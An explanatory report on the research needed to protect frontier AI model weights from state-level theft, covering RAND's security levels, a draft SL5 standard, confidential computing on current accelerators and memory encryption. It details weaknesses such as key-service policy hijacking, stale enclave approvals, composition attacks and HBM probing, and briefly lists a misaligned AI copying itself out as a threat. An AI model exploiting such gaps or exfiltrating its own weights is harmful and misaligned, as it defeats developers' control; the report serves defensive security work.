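# The research and development needed to protect AI model weights from top state attackers

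## What the highest security level demands and what is missing

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they determine what it can do. For the largest models, they fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. The developer cannot simply lock the weights away, because thousands of chips have to read them continuously while the model trains or answers users. Protecting them is hardest when the thief is a state intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research institute, calls protection against such a thief Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level of its scale.

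RAND (2024) focused on weights because a thief who has them can skip nearly all the expensive steps in building a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which is small and hard to keep secret, and computing time, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND found that at least one model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of its day.

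### Where the weights sit

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Its processor reads weights as it computes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The accelerator takes its work from a host, an ordinary computer with a CPU and an operating system. A frontier model is too big for one accelerator's memory, so operators split it across many. These accelerators exchange intermediate results through the interconnect, the links inside a server, rack or cluster.

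Encryption at rest protects weights stored on a server, so someone who removes the disk gets only scrambled data. Encryption in transit protects them on the network. Both are ordinary practice, and RAND expects them by the second of its five security levels. But the accelerator needs the decrypted weights to multiply them by the user's data. Neither kind of encryption protects the weights during this computation, and on a conventional machine an intruder who controls the host can read what the accelerator is processing.

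Confidential computing protects data in use by isolating a computation in hardware from the machine's owner and operating system. The isolated area of the processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). A device's security checks depend on its root of trust, a small hardware component that holds the device's identity keys. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what it is and what software it is running, which lets a remote party check a machine before sending it secrets.

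### RAND's five levels

RAND based each security level on the capability of the attackers it is meant to stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and assigned defenses to match.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Independent layers of defense |
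|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | none specified |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | none specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and real access | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 4 |
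| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if it should still hold after every other layer has failed.

RAND says systems at the lower security levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but it defines an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the strongest states. Such an operation has a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, access built up over decades, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications. The leading states mount only a handful of these operations, but they can run more than 100 a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

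An SL5 system includes everything from the four levels below. SL4 already calls for confidential computing, limits on how fast data can leave, and specialized hardware at every outside connection. At SL5, weights can be stored in two ways. One is on a completely isolated network, which RAND expects developers to use for training and much of their research. The other, for models in daily use, is in a device modeled on the hardware security module (HSM), the tamper-resistant box in which certificate authorities keep the keys used to vouch for websites. The new device would hold the weights, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for releasing the weights.

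The rest of the list runs from mathematics to armed guards:

- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof of correctness, for the hardware components on which the weights' security depends
- injected noise and delays against side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or stray emissions, and computation whose running time does not vary with the weights
- weekly inspections for drill holes and swapped cables, and no one ever alone with the system
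- software and hardware built in-house or obtained from extremely reliable sources
- keys that nobody can recover once lost

One of RAND's requirements is impossible to meet as written. It calls for an enclosure at "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", but its explanation was narrower. It did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products. A developer willing to train a model on an isolated network in a guarded room and keep it there would start from known practice, because governments have long run such networks. RAND called for more R&D so that organizations could run production models at SL5, and it expected developers to need help from the national security community as well.

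### Disagreement among the experts

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they split on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an SL5-grade operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They disagreed most about the measures that would most damage productivity and company culture.

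If either extreme view were correct, most of the R&D would be pointless. The view that SL3 suffices is the weaker of the two. RAND identified eight attack methods that it judged infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and the SL3 benchmark is not designed to stop them. Even organizations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have suffered severe breaches.

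Public evidence cannot settle whether SL5 defenses would hold. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Still, RAND's feasibility scores suggest that even the strongest states would not succeed with every method. Against a company with only basic defenses, the experts gave these states a 20 to 40 percent chance of exploiting a deliberately planted backdoor in an access-control system, but put bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates each above 80 percent. The high scores for attacks through employees are a good argument for the hardware route, since a bribed employee is much less useful to an attacker if no employee can extract the weights.

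The experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound, modern security infrastructure is valuable and that confidential computing is the strategic next step. They considered confidential computing feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 and hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, has made the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into something a developer could build. Its stated aim, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is "optionality", meaning that American AI developers should be able to raise their security to SL5 within months of deciding to, without deploying all of it now. The project brings together staff of AI companies, chip providers, data center operators and government security specialists.

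The first draft of the SL5 standard, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that US agencies use, and includes only requirements with long lead times. It keeps RAND's assumption of an attacker with about 1,000 experts, years to work, and up to $1 billion. RAND dealt with theft of weights, but the draft also covers research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as copying.

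The draft's main use case is a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research and increasingly values its model for internal work rather than for serving customers. The draft's network is air-gapped (not connected to any outside network) and nothing on it is open to the public, which avoids the part of SL5 that RAND found hardest. A company that also wanted to sell access to the same model would still face that problem.

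The air-gapped network contains weight enclaves, the only areas where systems may access protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Enclaves run only tested, cryptographically signed code, and nobody may program interactively in them. Experiments that AI models write and launch run elsewhere on the network, in confined machines. A physical limit on outbound bandwidth is the last safeguard if every other measure fails, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The wider network may join several sites, with at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on each link.

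The draft treats the host as potentially hostile, so data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator revokes the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data and computing on it, and restores access only after encrypting the results. It must also keep its keys where the host cannot reach them, encrypt everything it sends over the interconnect, reject unsigned code, and resist physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted.

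Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips did not meet this standard. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host's CPU, so the accelerator does not control them itself. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Current products have no defense against composition attacks, in which an intruder combines individually permitted operations to copy out secrets.

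The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect data crafted to poison or manipulate a model, and states that breakthroughs are necessary. Another open question is whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker even with several encryption devices in series. If they can't, training one model across distant sites may be impractical. The most basic uncertainty for hardware planning, raised in an appendix, is whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time. Version 0.1 lists a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out among the threats, but omits measures aimed specifically at it.

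### Where leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*). Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, told the *Financial Times* that the two companies do not fully meet even level 3 (ynet, *חשש בארה"ב*, 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, also put frontier companies at roughly level 3.

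According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterized the assessments and objected that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The lack of access is a fair reason to doubt the exact grade. It matters less for judging the distance to SL5, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had described state attackers with novel chains of exploits as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and had added that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company at SL3 has prepared for an attacker with a thousandth of the budget that SL5 assumes.

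RAND defined its attacker levels by number of people and budget before AI could do much of the hacking. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, have since broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. On December 4, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-driven tool called Artex to enter several US agencies' systems, including sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. If such tools let small teams do the work of large ones, RAND's head counts will overstate how many people an attack at each level requires.

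### Three kinds of gap

Some of the missing technology already works in other fields, but nobody has adapted it to AI hardware. Some exists only as prototypes. For the rest, it is uncertain whether a solution exists. The table sorts the main items into these three groups, though several placements are matters of judgment, and a single item can contain parts that belong in different groups.

| Missing part | Kind of gap | Why it belongs there |
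|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and memory that withstand physical attack | Exists outside AI hardware | HSMs already resist tampering, but they are small, cool-running devices |
| Fast transfer across an isolated boundary | Exists outside AI hardware | Governments use one-way data diodes and cross-domain solutions, which inspect data passing between networks; AI clusters need far more throughput |
| Confidential computing across a cluster without trust in the host | Prototype | A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes the CPU from the trusted parts; Blackwell still relies on it |
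| Safer host processors | Prototype | CHERI, a design that attaches enforced bounds and permissions to every memory pointer, has run mainly on research hardware at this class of processor |
| A device that runs a model and cannot release its weights | Feasibility unknown | RAND knew of no implementation |
| Proof that a finished accelerator matches its design | Feasibility unknown | Formal verification covers the design of selected components; a factory could still alter the chip |
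| Reliable screening of data for hidden attacks on models | Feasibility unknown | Thiergart and colleagues call it an open research problem |

Some of what is missing from SL5 appears to need research as well as engineering, although RAND wrote that it had avoided measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. The HSM-like device is an example. Building a sealed box that accepts and returns text is plausibly an engineering task. If the box also allows fine-tuning, its owner needs assurance that nobody can reconstruct the weights from the gradients (the correction signals that training produces) or from a long series of answers. RAND listed preventing such extraction among its unresolved questions. A competent team with enough money and time can expect to finish the engineering, but the same resources would not guarantee that the research succeeds.

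The split between engineering and research also depends on which definition of SL5 a developer adopts. RAND's definition covers only the theft of weights, and meeting it is mostly engineering, with a few research problems. The Task Force's definition also covers sabotage through poisoned data, which adds a problem that the Task Force does not expect current methods to solve.

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale NASA devised in the 1970s that now has nine levels. At levels 1 to 3, researchers observe a principle, formulate an application and test the critical idea in an experiment. At levels 4 to 6, they validate components in a laboratory, then in realistic conditions, and then demonstrate a prototype in those conditions. At level 7, they demonstrate a prototype in its real operating environment. At level 8, the system is finished and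 qualified, and at level 9 it has been proven in actual use.

A technology's readiness level depends on its setting. An HSM guarding a certificate authority's keys is at level 9. The same tamper protection around a hundred-kilowatt rack of accelerators, with coolant and thousands of cables passing through the enclosure, is at the laboratory stages until someone builds and tests it. The scale also doesn't measure resistance to attack. A security feature in everyday commercial use counts as level 9 even if a state laboratory could defeat it in a week, so a component for SL5 needs evidence that it resists attack as well as a high readiness level.

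## Confidential computing across a cluster of AI chips

Confidential computing on accelerators already scores high on the readiness scale, because NVIDIA has shipped it since 2023 and cloud companies rent it out. But SL5 requires protection that spans thousands of chips and holds when an attacker controls the host, which is more than those products provide.

### From stored weights to a running model

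*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how a developer can serve a model on machines whose operator cannot read the weights. It assumes that attackers control everything outside the TEE. The design has seven steps, each of which requires trusting different people or components.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts that key with a second key, and keeps the second key in a key management service. The encrypted files can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. The developer has to trust the cipher, and also the machines on which the unencrypted weights existed until then.
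2. Engineers build the small program that will load and run the model. They record its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer has to trust the audit of the source code and the machines that compiled it. If the build is exactly reproducible, several parties can compile the program separately and compare the results.
3. Ordinary software on the host starts the program inside a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights. The host can refuse to cooperate, but it handles only ciphertext, so nobody has to trust it with secrets.
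4. The hardware produces an attestation. It contains measurements of the firmware, operating system and program, plus a temporary public key generated inside the TEE, all signed with a key rooted in the chip. The developer has to trust the chip's maker to have kept its root keys secret and to have built hardware that measures correctly. Anyone who extracts a signing key by physical attack can forge the statement.
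5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy. If they match, it unlocks the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back, so that only this TEE can read it. The developer has to trust the key service and everyone who can change its policy.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model. The developer has to trust the hardware's isolation and the program itself, which could leak weights through its output if it had a flaw.
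7. The program encrypts the answer for the user, and the host forwards it. If the user's device encrypted the question for the TEE, the user need not trust the host either. In a simpler arrangement the service provider decrypts the question first, which exposes the conversation to the provider but not the weights.

Step 5 is probably the easiest to attack, because the attacker doesn't have to break any hardware. If the key service and the encrypted weights belong to the same cloud account, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can edit the policy, request decryption and steal the weights. The developer could run the key service on its own machine instead, but it would then have to write its own code for checking attestations, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult and prone to security mistakes.

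RAND's two highest levels effectively require a third option, in which the key is generated inside the TEE and never leaves it. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so their keys would have to stay in the memory of a protected program that never shuts down. If every copy of that program stopped at once, the weights would become permanently unreadable.

Old approvals are a danger too. If engineers replace a flawed loading program but the key service still accepts the old version, an attacker can run that version on genuine hardware, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The developer therefore has to withdraw old approvals promptly.

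The design leaves out the links between accelerators, and it covers inference but not training. A developer that trains on ordinary machines and encrypts the weights afterward has already exposed them to those machines. For SL4 and SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copy, or training inside a TEE from the start.

Designers must also choose which processor decrypts the weights. With a single TEE on the accelerator, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the host's CPU passes along data it can't read. With TEEs on both, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them across. The two-TEE design needs fewer changes to existing software, but an attacker who breaks the CPU's TEE gets the weights without attacking the accelerator.

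### How NVIDIA's chips do it

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations use two TEEs. The CPU's TEE is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor hides from the host's operating system and administrators. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU's startup. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it proves its identity with a key fused into the chip. NVIDIA's driver, running in the confidential virtual machine, sets up a session key with the GPU. Programs may run only after the GPU passes attestation. From then on, data moving between the CPU and the GPU is encrypted with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also reveals tampering. Both ends count messages, so decryption fails if an attacker records a message and resends it.

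The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it. This extra copying takes time. Blackwell can avoid it with TDISP, a newer standard that brings a device into the CPU's TEE and works alongside encryption of the connection. The CPU must also support TDISP, and any switch between the CPU and GPU must pass the encrypted traffic.

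In confidential mode, the GPU closes its debugging port and turns off its performance counters, which could reveal information about the computation. The server's remote-management controller can read little more than the card's health. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, so a service that holds the keys to real weights should not release those keys to a GPU running in that mode.

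| Generation | Largest protected unit | Links between GPUs | CPU that must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs and 4 switches in one server | Unencrypted | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Encrypted | NVIDIA's own Vera CPU |

Hopper's original confidential mode covered one GPU at a time. For larger models, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, which puts a whole eight-GPU server into one confidential virtual machine and attests the switches as well as the GPUs. To gain speed, Protected PCIe leaves NVLink, the connection between the GPUs, unencrypted, so anyone able to tap those links inside the server can read what the GPUs exchange.

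elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer from early 2026, lists further weaknesses in the H100, the main Hopper chip. Some control data stays in plaintext, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. Hopper's confidential mode also doesn't support large-scale training.

Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink, but the software to use it came much later. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024. More than a year later, its 580 driver series offered general support for the B200 with only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, and could not replace encryption keys during a session. A user later reported in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full link encryption on the 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container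 software have since added the B300, alone or in groups.

NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, and it is now in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections among them. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA said at the launch that the CPU's confidential-computing feature made the rack-wide TEE possible. The developer must therefore still trust the CPU, but it now comes from NVIDIA instead of Intel or AMD. That leaves one fewer company to trust, but a single flaw or bribed engineer at NVIDIA could now affect both the CPUs and the GPUs.

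NVIDIA also offers a "Confidential Bare-Metal" option, in which an AI developer operates and verifies dedicated machines itself and doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider. This helps more against a dishonest provider than against an intruder who has taken over the developer's own host software, which is the threat the SL5 draft addresses.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

In early 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with confidential computing built into the chip, according to elsiejang1, who worked from public documentation.

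AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU through SEV-TIO, AMD's implementation of the TDISP standard. The link between the GPU and CPU is encrypted, but the GPU has no TEE of its own, so its security depends on the CPU's TEE and the link. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on SEV-SNP, the CPU technology that SEV-TIO builds on.

Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust, secure startup and protected debugging. But at an industry workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and said it might be added to the roadmap if demand grew. Google DeepMind's May 2024 safety framework had included TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level.

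Amazon's Nitro system isolates virtual machines from Amazon's staff, and it can attest that approved software is running before anyone decrypts the weights. Its protected enclaves have historically run only on the CPU. elsiejang1 found no equivalent of NVIDIA's protection in Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google and Amazon because it counts the lack of hardware memory encryption against their chips, even though the H100 doesn't encrypt its working memory either and relies on access control. The workshop statement is better evidence about the TPU because it concerns confidential computing as a whole.

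The gaps matter because developers use several kinds of chips. Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and a thief can target the least protected copy. A developer could confine its most sensitive model to chips with confidential computing, but much of its computing capacity would then be unavailable for that model.

### From one server to tens of thousands of chips

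A cluster of 36,000 Rubin GPUs fills 500 racks, with 72 GPUs in each. The largest unit that NVIDIA describes as a single protected domain is one rack, or 0.2 percent of the cluster, so the developer has to connect the racks securely.

NVLink encrypts traffic between GPUs inside a rack. Traffic between racks passes through network cards and switches onto InfiniBand or Ethernet, where NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt it at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVLink moves 3.6 terabytes per second, according to WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. That is 36 times as much, so encryption inside the rack needs dedicated circuits.

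The designer also has to decide which devices encrypt and decrypt the data. If the sending GPU encrypts it and only the receiving GPU can decrypt it, the network cards and switches in between carry only ciphertext and don't have to be trusted. If the network card encrypts the data, the card handles it in readable form and becomes another device to attest and defend. Some switches also speed up training by adding up numbers from many accelerators in transit. A switch can't add numbers protected by ordinary encryption, so it too would need a protected area, or the developer would have to give up the speedup.

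A single key for the whole cluster would be simple, but one compromised chip would then expose all the traffic. A separate key for each pair of GPUs limits the damage. A rack of 72 GPUs has 2,556 pairs, and a cluster of 36,000 has about 648 million. Most pairs never communicate, so far fewer keys are needed, but software still has to create, replace and destroy these keys without a person handling them. AES-GCM becomes unsafe if two messages use the same key and counter value, so the lack of key replacement in the early B200 release was a limitation for machines that run for months.

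Attestation has to cover the CPUs, switches and network cards as well as the GPUs. Every firmware update changes the measurements, and operators don't update 500 racks at once, so the key service has to accept both versions for a while. If the update fixed a security flaw, an attacker can use that interval to present a device still running the old version. The service that checks the attestations is also a target, as is any central controller. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 network processor introduces ASTRA, which StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes as a single control point for provisioning and isolating large AI systems. An attacker who took over ASTRA could use it to remove the isolation.

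Chips also fail. If each lasted five years on average, a cluster of 36,000 would lose about 20 a day. A replacement has a different identity key, so the operator has to enroll it, attest it and give it fresh session keys before it can load its share of the model from an encrypted checkpoint. The operator must automate this because a training run can't wait for people to approve each replacement. But automatically admitting 20 new devices a day also gives an attacker a good opportunity to introduce a tampered one, because attestation shows that a chip holds a genuine key and runs approved firmware, but not that it reached the data center unaltered.

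Confidential mode also makes repairs harder, because it blocks the debugging tools technicians normally use to find faults. Rubin can test itself while the system is running, which may partly make up for this. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, all the GPUs belong to one virtual machine, so one failed GPU presumably takes the other seven out of protected service until someone replaces it.

None of this appears to need a scientific discovery. Large operators already automate certificates, updates and repairs for huge fleets of servers. It is unusual to do so when the operator's own management software may be under an attacker's control, because operators normally rely on that software to determine which devices belong to the cluster.

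### What the protection costs in speed

Arithmetic inside the accelerator runs on decrypted numbers, so confidential computing barely slows it. The delay comes from encrypting, copying and checking data when it crosses a protected boundary. This slows a large model that spends seconds computing on a short question only slightly, but it has a greater effect on a small model that answers quickly or a job that moves data constantly.

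NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing delivers "up to 98%" of the performance of an unprotected system. This is the seller's best-case figure. NVIDIA doesn't specify the GPU, model or workload, and it says results vary with the full configuration.

Training across many GPUs is the harder test. The GPUs have to combine their gradients after each step, which keeps the links between them busy, and a delay on one link can hold up every chip that is waiting. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which suggests that encrypting it would have slowed the GPUs considerably. Blackwell should do much better, since its link encryption runs at or near the full speed of the link, according to a reply in the forum thread. But neither that remark nor the 98 percent figure is a measurement of a training run, and a developer automating its own research would care about training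 at least as much as about serving users. Any estimate of how much confidential computing would slow an SL5 training cluster is a guess until someone publishes results for a named model on hundreds of GPUs, with encryption both within and between racks.

### Taking the host out of the trusted parts

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built the single-TEE arrangement, in which only the accelerator holds the keys, in *Ascend-CC*. The team, mostly at Huawei's research center in Zurich, modified the firmware, driver and supporting software of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator, which has 32 gigabytes of HBM, but did not change the hardware. Two earlier designs also did not require trusting the host. One ran on reprogrammable chips, and the other, for a Graphcore accelerator, needed extensive hardware changes and ruled out interactive use.

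In Ascend-CC the developer encrypts the weights and the compiled operations, such as matrix multiplication, with a key agreed directly with the chip. The developer also adds a cryptographic code that fixes the order of the operations. The host copies the encrypted material into the accelerator's memory and gives the command to run. The accelerator's firmware then does the following:

1. It removes the host's access to that memory, and aborts if it can't.
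2. It checks that the queued operations match the approved sequence and that each one points to the right code.
3. It decrypts the operations, weights and input, and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the result with the key of the person who supplied the input.
5. It overwrites the old input with zeros and gives the host access to the encrypted result.

The second step deals with a host that tries to steal the weights without reading them directly. The host might insert a command that copies part of the model into the output, or leave the list of operations unchanged but redirect one of them to different code.

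Dhar and colleagues tested inference on a single accelerator, one request at a time. GPT-Neo, a very small model with 125 million parameters, slowed by 16 percent on a 50-token input and by 0.91 percent on about 2,000 tokens. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, generally slowed by less than 0.1 percent. Llama-3-ChatQA, with 8 billion parameters, slowed by 0.028 percent on about 2,000 tokens. Encrypting and decrypting a request takes around a tenth of a millisecond, a negligible share of the larger models' running time.

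Protection slows loading more, but loading happens only once. It lengthened GPT-Neo's loading time by 50 to 71 percent. The chip decrypted up to 6.1 gigabytes per second, and at that rate decrypting a 16-gigabyte model with 8 billion parameters would take about 2.6 seconds. In a cluster, each accelerator could decrypt its own share at the same time, so a much larger model need not take proportionally longer to load.

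These results are good evidence that a host-free design can be fast on one chip, but they provide little evidence about a cluster. The largest model tested is very small by frontier standards, a 70-billion-parameter model wouldn't have fitted in the chip's memory, and the experiments included no encrypted traffic between accelerators. Dhar and colleagues expected larger batches of requests, which commercial services use, to add only slightly to the slowdown. They also wrote that the design supports training, but they didn't measure it.

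The security case is weaker than the performance case. Dhar and colleagues argued only informally that the design resists a hostile host, and they excluded side channels from their analysis. Their firmware now does work that the CPU's TEE used to do, so a firmware bug could expose everything. They also assumed that the cloud provider supplies the system of certificates through which outsiders recognize a genuine chip. This is awkward because the design treats the provider as an enemy, although the manufacturer's signature on the chip's keys limits what a dishonest provider could fake.

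### What the draft SL5 standard asks for beyond current products

Thiergart and colleagues named Ascend-CC as a promising way to meet their draft requirements. Under the draft, the host must not have access to keys or decrypted data, and accelerators must authenticate one another directly, without going through the host, before they exchange data.

The finding that products fell short was about Blackwell. Rubin has narrowed the gap by encrypting connections across a whole rack, but its protected domain includes the CPU, so the main objection still applies.

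Of the requirements, protection against composition attacks is the furthest from being available in a product. Signing each operation does not prevent these attacks, because a host that chooses the order and memory addresses of legitimate operations, such as a copy command and a matrix multiplication, can still use them to move weights into the output. The draft offers two possible remedies. Firmware could verify the whole sequence, as Ascend-CC does. Or the developer could merge many operations into one large program and verify that it leaks nothing, alone or in combination with others. The developer could do this without the chip maker's help, but its engineers would have much more to write and check.

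Both methods suit inference best, because a finished model repeats nearly the same operations for every request. Researchers who train, fine-tune or examine a model constantly change their code, and each change would need a new approved sequence or a newly verified program. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of either method for that work as an open question.

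## Encrypting accelerator memory and resisting physical attack

Ascend-CC hides the weights from the host, but the accelerator decrypts them into its memory before computing. NVIDIA's confidential mode does the same. The hardware controls which components may read that memory, but the weights are stored there unencrypted. An attacker who can reach the memory cells, or the wires leading to them, would not need to break any encryption to read the weights.

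### Why HBM holds unencrypted weights

The main reason not to encrypt HBM is speed. An accelerator reads weights from HBM on every pass through the model, at trillions of bytes per second. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how a model is laid out in GPU memory, encrypting HBM would impose "prohibitive overhead" on every access. Chip designers also argue that encryption isn't worth the trouble because HBM is so hard to reach physically.

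Ordinary server memory comes on removable modules that plug into slots, and its signals cross the motherboard on exposed metal traces. HBM sits inside the same package as the processor, with no slots or exposed traces. *BOLT* (2025), a design for secure HBM accelerators, describes how manufacturers stack the memory dies, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and mount the stack beside the processor on a thin slab of silicon. The connections are microscopic, and a single HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines.

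*LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) traces the assumption that HBM is safe without encryption to Graviton, an early research design for GPU TEEs. It reports that NVIDIA regards attacks on HBM as hypothetical and leaves them out of its threat model, and it makes the same assumption. The assumption is based on HBM's packaging and the lack of any published attack.

That is probably good enough against criminals, but it is weak evidence that the memory would be safe from a state with a billion dollars. Laboratories that diagnose faulty chips routinely open packages, thin the silicon and place probes on internal wires. A thief would also have to keep the chip running and cool while taking it apart, because HBM loses its contents without power.

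Memory cells keep their charge for a few seconds after the power goes off, and for longer when they are cold. In a cold-boot attack, a thief chills a memory module, moves it to another machine and reads the remaining data. HBM can't be moved without its processor. The H100 also locks its memory at a reset until its firmware has wiped the old contents, according to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. The wipe stops a thief from restarting the GPU and reading leftover data through it, but doesn't stop one who reads the HBM stack directly.

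The size of frontier models also helps the defender. A model with two terabytes of weights needs at least seven GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, and a thief would have to open all of them while they were running, because each holds a different part of the model. Probing HBM is therefore a poor way to steal a whole model as long as easier routes exist.

### What current chips encrypt

The H100 leaves HBM unencrypted, but sources conflict on Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the cost of running models in TEEs, says the B100 encrypts both HBM and NVLink. *CloakLM*, published nine months later, says both Hopper and Blackwell leave HBM in plaintext, protected by access controls. *CloakLM* is more likely to be right. No cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode when the 2025 study appeared, and in NVIDIA's description of Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur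 present NVLink encryption as the new feature and do not mention HBM encryption.

It is less clear whether Rubin, which uses HBM4, encrypts data on the wires between the processor and the HBM inside each GPU package. VentureBeat reports that it "encrypts every bus" across the rack's GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections, but "every bus" may not include those wires. A developer planning around Rubin would need a written answer from NVIDIA.

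The move to HBM4 doesn't itself bring encryption. A memory stack stores whatever bits the memory controller sends it, so whoever designs the controller decides whether to encrypt them. StorageReview reports that NVIDIA's NVHBM moves the memory controller from the processor to the bottom die of the HBM stack, and that Amazon's Trainium4 will be the first chip to use it. Encrypting data in that bottom die would protect the memory dies, but data would travel from the processor to the stack unencrypted. Encrypting on the processor would protect both the link and the memory dies.

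### How memory encryption works

An encryption engine encrypts data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it when it returns. The usual cipher is AES, which uses a secret key to turn each 16-byte block of data into another 16-byte block. The engine can use AES in several modes, which resist different attacks.

The simplest common method of encrypting memory is AES-XTS, which Intel's TDX uses for server memory. It mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is also the same. Someone monitoring the wires between the processor and memory can therefore see when a value at an address repeats. If that address holds only a few possible values, they can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value.

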